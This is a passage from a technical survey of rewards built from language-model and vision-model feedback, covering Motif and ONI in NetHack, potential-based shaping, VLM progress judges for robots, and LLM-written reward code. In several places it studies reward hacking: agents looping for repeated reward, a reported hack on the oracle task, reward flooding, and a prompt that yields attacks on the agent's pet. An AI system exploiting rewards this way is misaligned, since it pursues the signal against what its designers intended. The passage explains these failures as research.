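*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used this approach to train agents in NetHack. Its language model, Llama 2, is now several generations old, but the method remains a reference point for later work.

**Collecting the messages.** NetHack displays a text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." These messages served as captions, so the method didn't need a separate captioner. To collect them, Klissarov and colleagues trained an existing NetHack policy on the game score for a billion steps, in ten runs, and recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps, so the data include both weak early play and better late play. The data contain about ten million observations, with no actions or rewards, and yielded 500,000 pairs.

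The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 annotated pairs of messages. The prompt asked it to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and choose the one that showed more progress, or neither. The default prompt also included a hint to prefer play that raises the score, such as killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. A program searched each answer for the choice, prompted the model again if it found none, and dropped the pair if the second attempt also failed.

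In one example, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone", which appears when the player walks into a wall. Its explanation was that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon, which is wrong because a staircase up leads back towards the surface. The label is still reasonable, because finding a staircase and a helmet is better than hitting a wall.

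**Training the reward network.** A small convolutional network learned the preferences with the loss above, taking only the characters of the message as input. Klissarov and colleagues then shifted and scaled its outputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set everything below the median to zero. This supplied the missing zero point and removed some of the noise. It also removed every penalty, so the agent received zero reward for kicking its own kitten, even though that was among the lowest-ranked events.

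**Dividing by the count.** The last step reduces the reward for messages that the agent has already seen:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}\big[r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon\big]\;\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

Here *m* is the message, ε the median, and *N*(*m*) the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The first factor is 1 if the reward reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The exponent β was 3. If "The door opens." earns 1 the first time, it earns 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. The total for this message in an episode never exceeds about 1.2, however many doors the agent opens.

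The division was essential. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player, but the agent's action set didn't let it use them. Without the division, the agent got stuck in endless loops around objects it couldn't use.

**Training the policy.** The agent learned with PPO on a weighted sum of the two rewards:

$$r = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{env}}$$

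In some runs α₂ was zero, so the agent's only reward came from Llama 2's preferences. Llama 2 itself was not used in this stage. The policy network took in the map around the agent, the messages, and figures such as the agent's remaining health.

### Scores and baselines

Surprisingly, agents trained only on the Motif reward achieved higher game scores than agents trained directly on the score, and agents trained on both rewards did best. In some cases, the score was double that of the policies that had produced the dataset.

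The other tasks had sparse rewards. The agent received 50 points for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon, or for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. The main baseline was Random Network Distillation (RND), which adds a bonus for unfamiliar observations.

- On the second-level task, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate.
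- On the third-level and fourth-level tasks, agents trained on the environment reward alone or with RND never succeeded in the main comparison. Motif made considerable progress even without the environment reward, and more with it.
- On the oracle task, Motif with both rewards reached about 30%, mostly through a reward hack that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, while the baselines made no meaningful progress.

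Another baseline separated the effect of the preferences from the effect of the counting. It gave every message a value of 1 and kept the rest of the method, so the agent earned rewards for seeing varied messages. It was not competitive with Motif, so Llama 2's preferences contributed something.

Agents trained only on the score rushed down the stairs, where they found gold but also monsters too strong for them. Agents trained only on the Motif reward stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Agents trained on both built up their fighting skills before going down, which shortened their lives but raised their scores. The score also gives players a reason to kill their own pet. Agents trained only on the score did so in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained only on the Motif reward, though the latter figure varied widely between runs.

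Klissarov and colleagues attribute the results to rewards that arrive early. Llama 2 preferred messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which have no value in themselves but often lead to something that does. The score rewards only the later gain, so the agent has to discover the connection by itself.

The method's performance dropped only slightly when the dataset was cut to about 100,000 pairs, or when it excluded every episode that had scored above 700 points. The method failed with only a few tens of thousands of pairs. Larger versions of Llama 2 gave better results than smaller ones.

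### Changing the prompt changes the style of play

The goal is part of the prompt, so changing it requires only relabeling the same 500,000 pairs and then training a new reward network and policy. Klissarov and colleagues trained three agents this way and compared them with one whose prompt gave no hints about what to prefer.

| Agent | What the prompt favoured | What the prompt ruled out | Change |
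|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Gold | Fighting, going down | 106% more gold |
| Descender | Going down the stairs | Fighting, collecting gold | 17% more descents |
| Monster Slayer | Combat | Collecting gold, going down | 150% more kills |

The labels reflected more than the words of the prompt. The question "In what direction?", which appears when the agent interacts with a door, rose to the top of the ranking for both the Gold Collector and the Descender. There may be gold or a staircase behind a door. The Monster Slayer's reward favoured attacks on the agent's own pet, which the default reward had ranked near the bottom. Attacking the pet follows the instruction but is probably not what most people would want from it.

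A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning made no significant difference to the game score, but in the oracle task it produced an agent that actually went down to look for the oracle. A user can steer the policy by changing the prompt, but can't easily predict what a small edit will do.

### Labelling messages during training

Motif needs its dataset before training starts, and the original dataset came from training an agent on the game score for a billion steps. This is awkward for tasks with a sparse reward, because the method then also needs a denser reward to collect the data. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism and presents ONI, which labels the agent's own messages while the agent learns.

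The language model is too slow to label every step of training. In ONI, 480 copies of NetHack together produce about 30,000 steps per second. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, running on a separate graphics card, labelled about 810,000 messages over a run of 19 to 20 hours, or roughly 11 per second. At that rate, labelling all two billion steps of the run would take more than five years.

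ONI therefore never waits for the language model. Its asynchronous labelling works as follows:

1. When the agent meets a message without a label, the learning program adds it to a queue.
2. The language model takes the newest message from the queue, labels it and returns the answer.
3. The program stores the answer in a table and, in two of the three variants, uses it to update a reward model.
4. The policy keeps training all the while, with whatever reward is available at that moment.

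The language model labels only about 0.04% of the observations, and the system keeps 80% to 95% of its original speed. Zheng and colleagues tested three ways to turn the answers into a reward:

- **Retrieval** asks whether a single message is helpful and looks up the stored answer, 1 or 0, whenever the message returns. A message without a label earns nothing.
- **Classification** trains a network on the same answers. It pays 1 if the predicted probability of "helpful" exceeds 0.5, so it can also judge messages that the language model has not labelled.
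- **Ranking** asks for preferences between two messages and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model, as Motif does.

All three variants divide the reward by the cube of the message count. In the terms used so far, retrieval is a direct score with a cache, and only ranking uses preferences.

Classification matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but fell somewhat short on the oracle task. Without any environment reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience, depth, gold and area explored). Agents trained on the environment reward alone failed on all the sparse tasks. Each result comes from five runs, and the Motif agents had the benefit of the extra billion steps that went into their dataset.

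Retrieval came close to classification, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification. This is evidence that comparisons aren't always worth the trouble. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their agents saw only the small share of NetHack's messages that appear early in the game, where a rough division into helpful and unhelpful is enough. But the prompt for single messages contained four worked examples, such as a label for finding five gold pieces, while the prompt for pairs had none, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing.

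Another baseline in the same work shows how much the count contributes. It replaced the language model with a simple measure of similarity between the words of the message and those of the goal. With the division by the count, this baseline performed nearly as well as ONI and Motif, but without the division its success rate was zero on all three tasks tested. The baseline also failed when the goals became more complex. "Collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" use almost the same words, so it produced two agents with nearly identical behaviour. ONI's retrieval variant produced one agent that collected gold and one that fought.

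More labels did not necessarily help. When Zheng and colleagues gave the language model four graphics cards instead of one, it labelled many more messages, but the agents performed about the same. When they kept only 1% of the labels, classification still worked but retrieval got much worse. This is the clearest benefit of a reward model in their results, because a table can't apply its label for "You kill the newt!" to a similar message about a monster it has no entry for.

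The choice of pairs mattered more than their number. One version of ranking drew pairs from a pool in which each of about 70,000 distinct messages appeared only once, so the blank message was rarely compared even though it was one of the most common. This version failed to learn. The version that kept duplicates worked, probably because it estimated the reward best for the messages the agent saw most often.

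### Rewards that resemble a value function

The idea that preferences reward useful steps early was still mostly an interpretation in Motif. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues examined it more directly by plotting the reward from AI feedback at every step of an episode in a small grid room with a key, a locked door and a goal. The reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded with +1 at the goal.

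They then compared the learned rewards with value functions. A policy's value function gives its expected return from a given state. In the room with two keys, with γ = 0.99, a state 40 steps before the door opens has a value of about 0.67, and a state 10 steps before has a value of about 0.90. An agent that knew these values could judge each action by whether the next state has a higher value, without having to trace the final +1 back through dozens of actions.

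Klissarov and colleagues compared the language model's preferences with preferences derived from a policy's value function by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each. They repeated this at several stages of the policy's training. In three domains, the correlation between the two rose as the policy improved, and it was higher than the correlation with the environment reward. In the word game Wordle, where they could program a nearly optimal player, the match with that player's value function was almost perfect.

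The language model thus seems to rate a state by what a good player could do with it, even if the policy can't yet do the same. This goes wrong in the NetHack loops, for example, because armour is valuable only to an agent that can wear it.

A reward that resembles a value function also creates a problem if the agent receives it at every step. Suppose the agent receives 0.9 for each step it holds the blue key. It could collect a return of up to 90 by never opening the door, whereas opening it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Motif's count prevents this because waiting repeats the same message.

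### Exploration without a counter

Counting is easy with NetHack's short messages but hard with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore tried to replace the counter with an instruction in the prompt. They showed the language model two sequences of observations instead of two single ones and told it to avoid highly repetitive sequences. The resulting agents did about as well in NetHack as agents with the counter.

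This worked only if the language model kept labelling new sequences while the policy trained. When preferences were collected offline, before training, performance collapsed, probably because the policy changes quickly and soon produces behaviour unlike anything in the labelled data. A reward model fitted to old behaviour cannot score the new behaviour reliably.

The reward model also needed a history as input. Performance was equally poor when it saw only the current observation. The message "The door opens." is identical the first time and the fiftieth, so no function of that message alone can reward the first occurrence and ignore the rest.

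The collapse affects agents whose whole incentive to explore comes from the learned reward. Offline preferences can still be useful in other cases. Motif collected all its preferences in advance and still worked, but it also had the counter, which uses the agent's current history at every step. ONI has both a counter and fresh labels.

### Learning from wrong preferences

More recent work often uses images instead of messages, which makes the labels less reliable. Because earlier methods produced noisy rewards, *VLP* (2025) trains a dedicated annotator to compare robot videos, given a language instruction. This annotator can also label tasks it was not trained on.

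Another response is to accept the errors and limit the damage. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, asked small VLMs to compare images from simulated robot tasks and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. They then used its output as a potential Φ, an estimate of how promising a state is, and added only the change in potential to the environment reward:

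$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the state before the action and *s*′ the state after it. With γ = 0.99, a move from a potential of 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.294, and the move back costs 0.303. Going back and forth therefore earns nothing, and neither does standing still. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

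If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which no action can change. The best policy is therefore the same with or without the added term, however wrong the preferences are. Wrong preferences can still slow learning. The method also needs an environment reward, because the added term does not define a goal.

The labels in this experiment were poor. Müller and Kudenko tested the VLMs on 100 images per task, presenting every pair in both orders. A VLM that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

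| Task | Correct labels | Second image preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | 41% |
| Turn on a light | 60.4% | 56% |

The first four tasks come from Meta-World and used Ovis2, which was clearly biased towards whichever image came second. If Ovis2 picks the second image in both orders, the two labels contradict each other and pull the rewards of the two images together. The reward model gets less information from such a pair, but it doesn't learn the wrong order.

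Even so, the shaped reward improved on the sparse reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly for the drawer and the door, where the labels were no better than chance. For the button, it also led to faster learning than a hand-designed dense reward. Müller and Kudenko compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method whose learned reward they added directly to the environment reward. Adding it helped with the window and the microwave but interfered with learning for the button, the burner and the light. They ran each method five times per task.

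In a separate test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a program that gave the correct label a fixed share of the time, and ran each accuracy level 20 times. Agents learned faster with more accurate labels, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards. When most labels were wrong, agents did worse than the sparse baseline at first but eventually beat it, even when every label was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the extra reward makes the agent explore more, whether or not the labels are right. If so, part of the improvement with real VLMs may also have little to do with what the models recognise in the images.

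## Vision-language models that judge a robot's progress

The reward models for NetHack could rely on the game's own messages, but a camera pointed at a robot arm provides no text, and outside a simulator no variable records how far a drawer is open. A VLM can work without a captioner or the simulator's internal state, but it has to infer geometry, contact and time from pixels.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a saucer. In a flat image, a cup above the saucer can look the same as a cup behind it, and the gripper may hide the point where it touches the handle. If the image shows the cup in mid-air, the robot may be about to put it down or may have just picked it up again by mistake. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that progress depends on earlier events, so the current image may not contain enough information.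 A longer video helps, but a model that needs the whole episode can't guide the robot during it.

### The first visual rewards

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to compute rewards. CLIP maps both images and sentences to embeddings, so the reward can be the similarity between the current image and a description of the goal, as in ELLM but with an image in place of a caption. This requires no training, but the reward only measures how well the image matches the description. Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a semantic prior that often needs normalising or thresholding before use as a reward.

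RL-VLM-F (2024) trained a reward model on preferences, as Motif did, but the preferences came from a VLM choosing between two images. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that this method needs a separate reward model for each task. Most judges from 2026 are VLMs that take the instruction as part of their input and can score many tasks.

### Four kinds of output

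A number between 0 and 1 could represent a probability of success, the fraction of the work done or a measure of preference, so *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their output represents.

One of the three models in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) judges completion, returning 1 if the current image satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades the end of an episode on a finer scale, where 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement violated, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means everything is right.

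The second model of Wu and colleagues rates progress in the current image from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. SOLE-R1 generates reasoning about the video before it outputs a progress score. Robometer estimates progress for every frame, and also predicts success and a preference between two trajectories.

**Comparison of two moments.** The third model of Wu and colleagues receives an earlier and a later frame. It returns +1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is. Robo-Dopamine, another judge of this type, returns a signed number *H* between −1 and 1, which updates a running estimate of progress *p*:

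$$p' = \begin{cases} p + H(1-p) & \text{if } H \ge 0\\ p + Hp & \text{if } H < 0\end{cases}$$

From a progress of 0.5, a step of 0.4 leads to 0.7 and a step of −0.5 leads to 0.25. The estimate always stays between 0 and 1, but one wrong comparison shifts every later value.

**Token probability.** Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open VLMs understand videos better than their written percentages suggest, because language models handle numbers badly. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The reward is the log-probability that the next token is "True":

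$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

The reward is calculated from this probability, so the VLM never has to produce a number. If the probability rises from 1% to 20% as a cup approaches its saucer, the reward rises from −4.6 to −1.6.

| Judge | Parameters | Training data for judging | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Reward Models | 8 billion | Video frames from 24 sources, labelled by elapsed time | Completion, progress or a comparison, from three separate models |
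| RoboReward | 4 or 8 billion | 45,072 graded pairs of video and instruction | A grade from 1 to 5 for the episode |
| Robometer | 4 billion | Over a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, including failures | Progress, success and a preference |
| SOLE-R1 | 8 billion | Includes simulated failures, labelled with the simulator's internal information | Progress, after written reasoning |
| TOPReward | 8 billion in most tests | None | Log-probability of "True" |

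### Where the labels come from

Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which makes it hard to train a model to recognize failure. Wu and colleagues label each frame only by its position in the video, so a frame 70% of the way through gets the label 0.7 even if the robot has been standing still for several seconds.

Training on these labels lowered the average error on held-out videos from 0.378 to 0.302, but the share of exact answers barely changed, from 13.1% to 13.9%. These results are modest, because a model that always answered 0.5 would be useless as a reward but would have a lower error, 0.27, if all eleven labels are equally common in the test. Training also barely changed the completion model's accuracy, which went from 69.2% to 69.4%.

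Lee and colleagues instead create failure examples from videos of successful attempts. Their pipeline keeps the video but changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove shows partial progress if the new instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and no progress if it is to clean the pot. The pipeline also cuts successful videos short, so that the robot appears to have stopped halfway. A VLM then checks every new label against the grading rules. Real failures come from RoboArena, a collection in which people scored attempts by different robot policies.

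Lee and colleagues tested their judges on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 episodes whose grades people had checked. The invented failures greatly reduced the 4-billion-parameter judge's error, which averaged 0.845 grades with the full training data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without any invented failures. The 8-billion-parameter judge had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics.

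TOPReward avoids the labelling problem but depends heavily on the prompt format. With open models, it did much better than GVL, an earlier method that asks a VLM to estimate how complete the task is in each shuffled frame, as a percentage. It did worse than GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface imposes a chat format.

### Policies trained on the scores

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment closest to training a small policy. They used a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, rather than a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. After learning from demonstrations, the policy rarely succeeded at the two test tasks. It then practised on a real robot arm for 6,000 steps per task, in episodes of at most 70 steps, with one reward at the end of each episode.

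| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between RoboReward and the person is only five successes on the first task and two on the second. The improvement over the starting policy is much too large to be explained by chance variation between trials.

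Wu and colleagues trained a much larger policy, the VLA π0.5, with PPO on simulated manipulation tasks. They requested a new score every ten steps and used it as the reward at each step until the next request. Four of the judges can be compared under this same protocol.

| Reward | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 53.4% |
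| Large Reward Models, comparison | 56.6% |
| Large Reward Models, completion | 57.0% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Environment reward from the simulator | 60.7% |

Two of the judges made the policy worse, and the best one improved it by 3.3 points. Each row describes a single trained policy whose success rate varied by one to three points between test seeds, so the order of the middle rows means little. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points. RoboReward was at a disadvantage because it was built to grade finished episodes. Adding the three outputs of Large Reward Models together gave a success rate of 55.3%, lower than using any one of them alone.

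The type of output also affects how long scoring takes. A progress score took 0.36 seconds, while a comparison took 7.1 seconds because the model first wrote a short explanation. The run of about 768,000 steps needs about 76,800 scores. Computing them one after another would take under 8 hours with progress scores and more than 6 days with comparisons.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues moved the scoring out of the control loop. They recorded 60 attempts per task, scored them, and retrained the policy to imitate the best ones. They repeated high-scoring attempts several times in the training data, cut middling ones shortly after their best moment, and left out poor ones. The table gives successes out of 60.

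| Task | Before | Selected by Qwen3-VL without extra training | Selected by the trained progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

A poor judge can make the policy worse, as it did on the drawer task, where imitating the wrong attempts cut successes from 28 to 11. No run imitated all 60 attempts equally, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in the last column comes from the scores.

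Chen and colleagues also trained a large VLA, π0, by imitation. Their method weights each moment of a demonstration by the change in the TOPReward score:

$$w = \min\{\exp(0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})),\ 2\}$$

A rise in the probability of "True" from 1% to 20% gives a weight of 1.8, and a fall from 20% to 1% gives 0.55. Across six real tasks with 50 demonstrations each, the average score rose from 4.8 out of 10 with ordinary imitation to 6.8, with proportional credit for partly finished tasks. This is a milder test than reinforcement learning because the weights are always positive and the data are demonstrations, so a wrong score from the vision-language model can only shift the emphasis between actions that a person chose.

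### Agreement with labels and success of the policy

Most of the evidence about visual judges concerns their agreement with labels, which is much easier to measure than the success of a trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained diffusion policies on three simulated tasks with judges of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the policy's performance. Among the types of learned reward they compared, progress scores, whether continuous or in five grades, worked nearly as well as the true reward, but a yes/no verdict did much worse.

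The correlation is less reliable across different designs. Chen and colleagues built ManiRewardBench, which covers 130 real manipulation tasks on four robot platforms, and measured whether scores rise during successful videos. Out of a perfect 1, TOPReward reached 0.942, Robometer 0.858, and GVL 0.316 (using the same VLM as TOPReward). But in the π0.5 experiment, Robometer did better than TOPReward.

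One reason is that this measure rewards any score that rises with time, so a clock would get a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired successful videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward dropped from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in the probability of "True" from about 19% to 0.6%, so TOPReward clearly depends on the instruction. With a score that combined several prompts, it also ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer.

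Three of the 2026 benchmark studies measure only agreement with labels: Liang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*. They are the best source for error rates, but they can't show how well a policy would learn from any of these judges.

### False positives

Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, with natural failures and recoveries. Their labels record whether each condition of the task holds at each moment, so if the robot places a book on a shelf and later knocks it off, the labelled progress falls.

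The table gives results for the five judges, a general-purpose model and a clock. The first column is the correlation between scores and elapsed time in successful videos, and the second is the agreement between final scores and how much of the task was completed. The last column is an F1 score, from 0 to 1, for detecting when progress falls.

| Judge | Elapsed time | Final completion | Falls in progress |
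|---|---|---|---|
| Large Reward Models, progress | 0.198 | 0.157 | 0.136 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.683 | 0.196 | 0.225 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| A clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

To measure false positives, Liang and colleagues collected failures that resemble successes. In some, the robot makes the right motion without the intended effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In others, it handles the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place. They counted how many of these failures scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. Half or more did with TOPReward, but only a few did with Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol.

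Wrong placements were especially hard to detect while the robot was still working. Putting an object in the wrong bowl looks like progress, unlike dropping it, unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. General-purpose VLMs reported a decline in progress after a wrong placement barely more often than at other times. Robometer did better but still missed at least half of these cases.

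Final scores are more useful. When Robometer or RoboReward ranked the videos, the top 10% contained about twice as many complete successes as a random 10%. A judge can therefore be good enough to pick attempts for imitation even when its moment-by-moment scores are unreliable.

### Mistakes and recovery

RoboReward detected only 4% of the drops in progress. Its output stayed the same in about three-quarters of the one-second intervals with a real change, because its five grades are too coarse for small steps. Robometer detected 26% of the drops, but more than four out of five of its detections were false alarms. TOPReward detected about half, but only 11% of its detections were correct. Random guesses would have been right about as often, since progress really dropped in about one interval in ten.

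Accuracy also depends on how the model is shown the video. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of the falls when it received the whole video, and 74% of its reports of a fall were correct. It detected 36% when it received two moments at a time, but only 33% of its reports were correct.

In one video, a robot that is supposed to put books back knocks over the shelf, which wipes out all its progress. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores from nine judges. Five judges' scores dropped at that moment, and two others' ended higher than they were before the accident.

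Wang and colleagues address the lack of setbacks in the training data. Some earlier methods imitated setbacks by playing successful videos backwards, but real mistakes, such as dropping a bottle, don't look like success in reverse. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 real episodes of two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers. People marked the frames with errors, and a fixed rule lowers the target progress during those frames and raises it again afterwards, so the size of the drop is chosen rather than measured.

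The judge REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values. When two stages look alike, it chooses the likely value closest to its previous estimate rather than an average, which could match neither stage. For example, if an image fits both 0.2 and 0.7, an average would give 0.45. On the bottle task, this selection method reduced the average error from 0.060 to 0.033. SARM, an earlier judge trained on the same targets, had an average error of 0.035. On parcels, where only one test episode contained a mistake, the method made no useful difference.

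REMORA's low error cannot be compared with the general judges' results, because REMORA was trained on annotated examples of the same two tasks. Its average error also mostly reflects normal work, since only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames are marked as mistakes. SARM ordered the moments within the bottle episodes slightly better than REMORA, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959.

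### Unusual viewpoints and missing evidence

A VLM can misjudge progress when the camera viewpoint changes, even if it has a demonstration to compare with. Zhang and colleagues gave models images of a complete demonstration and one image from an attempt at the same task, and asked them to estimate the attempt's progress as a percentage. The table shows the error in percent for attempt images taken from the same viewpoint as the demonstration and from a different one.

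| Model | Same viewpoint | Different viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 21.4 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 |
| ProgressLM, 3 billion parameters | 10.3 | 15.2 |

Zhang and colleagues trained ProgressLM to judge a robot's progress, using 45,000 examples from other tasks. The model is small, which suggests that the right training data can matter more than scale. However, it refused to answer 11.7% of answerable questions when the viewpoint was new, compared with 0.1% when the viewpoint was the same.

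Errors also vary widely between robots and scenes. RoboReward's error averaged 0.665 grades overall but was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.37 on one collection of videos to 1.49 on another.

Sometimes the camera doesn't capture the detail a judge needs. In the videos of Liang and colleagues, more than a third of the single views gave incomplete or insufficient evidence, and nearly every judge did worse on those views. None of the 27 judges had a way to report that a view was inconclusive. When the view contained no evidence about the task, most of the models that compared two moments still reported progress. Extra cameras helped SOLE-R1 and the Robo-Dopamine models, which accept several views as separate inputs, but not Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single image.

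## Reward functions written as code, and how they compare with model judgements

Reward code is a program that a language model writes before training. It reads the simulator's variables directly, and these include much of what a camera can miss, such as how far a drawer is open, whether the gripper touches the handle or which key the agent carries.

People have long written reward functions by hand, usually with a lot of trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

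### A program for the room with two keys

In plain language, a reward program for the room could look like this:

```
At the start of each episode:
    had_key = no

After each step:
    reward = 0
    if the agent carries the blue key and had_key = no:
        add 0.2 to reward
        had_key = yes
    if the blue door opens on this step:
        add 1 to reward
    return reward
```

An agent that fetches the blue key and opens the door receives a total reward of 1.2. The variable *had_key* limits the bonus to once per episode. Without it, the agent could get more reward by holding the key than by opening the door, as can also happen with rewards that resemble a value function.

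Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, call this mistake reward flooding. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward programs for nine MiniGrid tasks and four continuous-control tasks, and the two common faults in its first attempts were flooding and misreading the interface. A program that misreads the interface in the room above might, for example, test for the number that stands for a door instead of the one that stands for a key.

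To repair these faults, they trained a policy on each program for 500 episodes and applied a few simple rules to the results. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the policy succeeded less than 20% of the time, the next prompt to Haiku included a warning about possible flooding. If the average reward and the success rate were both below 0.1, the prompt included a warning that the reward might be too weak. Haiku then revised the program, up to three times.

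In DoorKey, with an 8-by-8 grid, PPO succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without a reward program and in 97.6% with a revised one. In KeyCorridor, a harder search for a key, the success rate was 31.2% with Haiku's first program and 86.7% after revision, though runs varied widely. Reward code can also lower the success rate. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, it fell from 64.4% to 38.2% with the first programs and recovered only to 54.4% with revised ones.

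Much of the improvement seems to come from better instructions. In a further test, Wang and colleagues put a full description of the interface and the general warnings into the first prompt, using Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks. Revision did not beat a single attempt by a statistically significant margin in any of the six combinations. Sampling a population of programs with four model calls and the same number of episodes was also competitive.

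With a single reward program, success depends heavily on which program the language model happens to write. In DoorKey, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between programs, but only 0.3 between training runs.

### Language to Rewards

One way to reduce these errors is to let the language model write very little code. In 2023, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, programmed the reward terms themselves and let GPT-4 choose among them and set their numbers. When a user asked a four-legged robot to stand up on two feet, the system worked in three stages:

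1. GPT-4 described the motion by filling in a template for this type of robot. The description included a torso pitched at 90 degrees and 0.7 metres above the ground, with the front feet lifted to 0.7 metres.
2. A second prompt asked GPT-4 to turn the description into function calls, such as one that sets the target height and pitch of the torso.
3. The functions combined these targets into a reward.

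The reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each residual *r*ᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target, ψᵢ holds the target, *n*ᵢ turns the residual into a cost that is lowest when the residual is zero, and *w*ᵢ is the weight. Suppose the cost is the residual's absolute value and the weight is 1. With a target height of 0.7 metres, a torso at 0.3 metres contributes −0.4 to the reward and a torso at 0.6 metres contributes −0.1, so the reward increases as the torso rises toward the target.

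Yu and colleagues used these rewards with a planner, which searches for good actions in a simulation at every control step. They did not train a policy on the rewards. Their results therefore show that the rewards described the tasks well, but not that a small network could learn from them.

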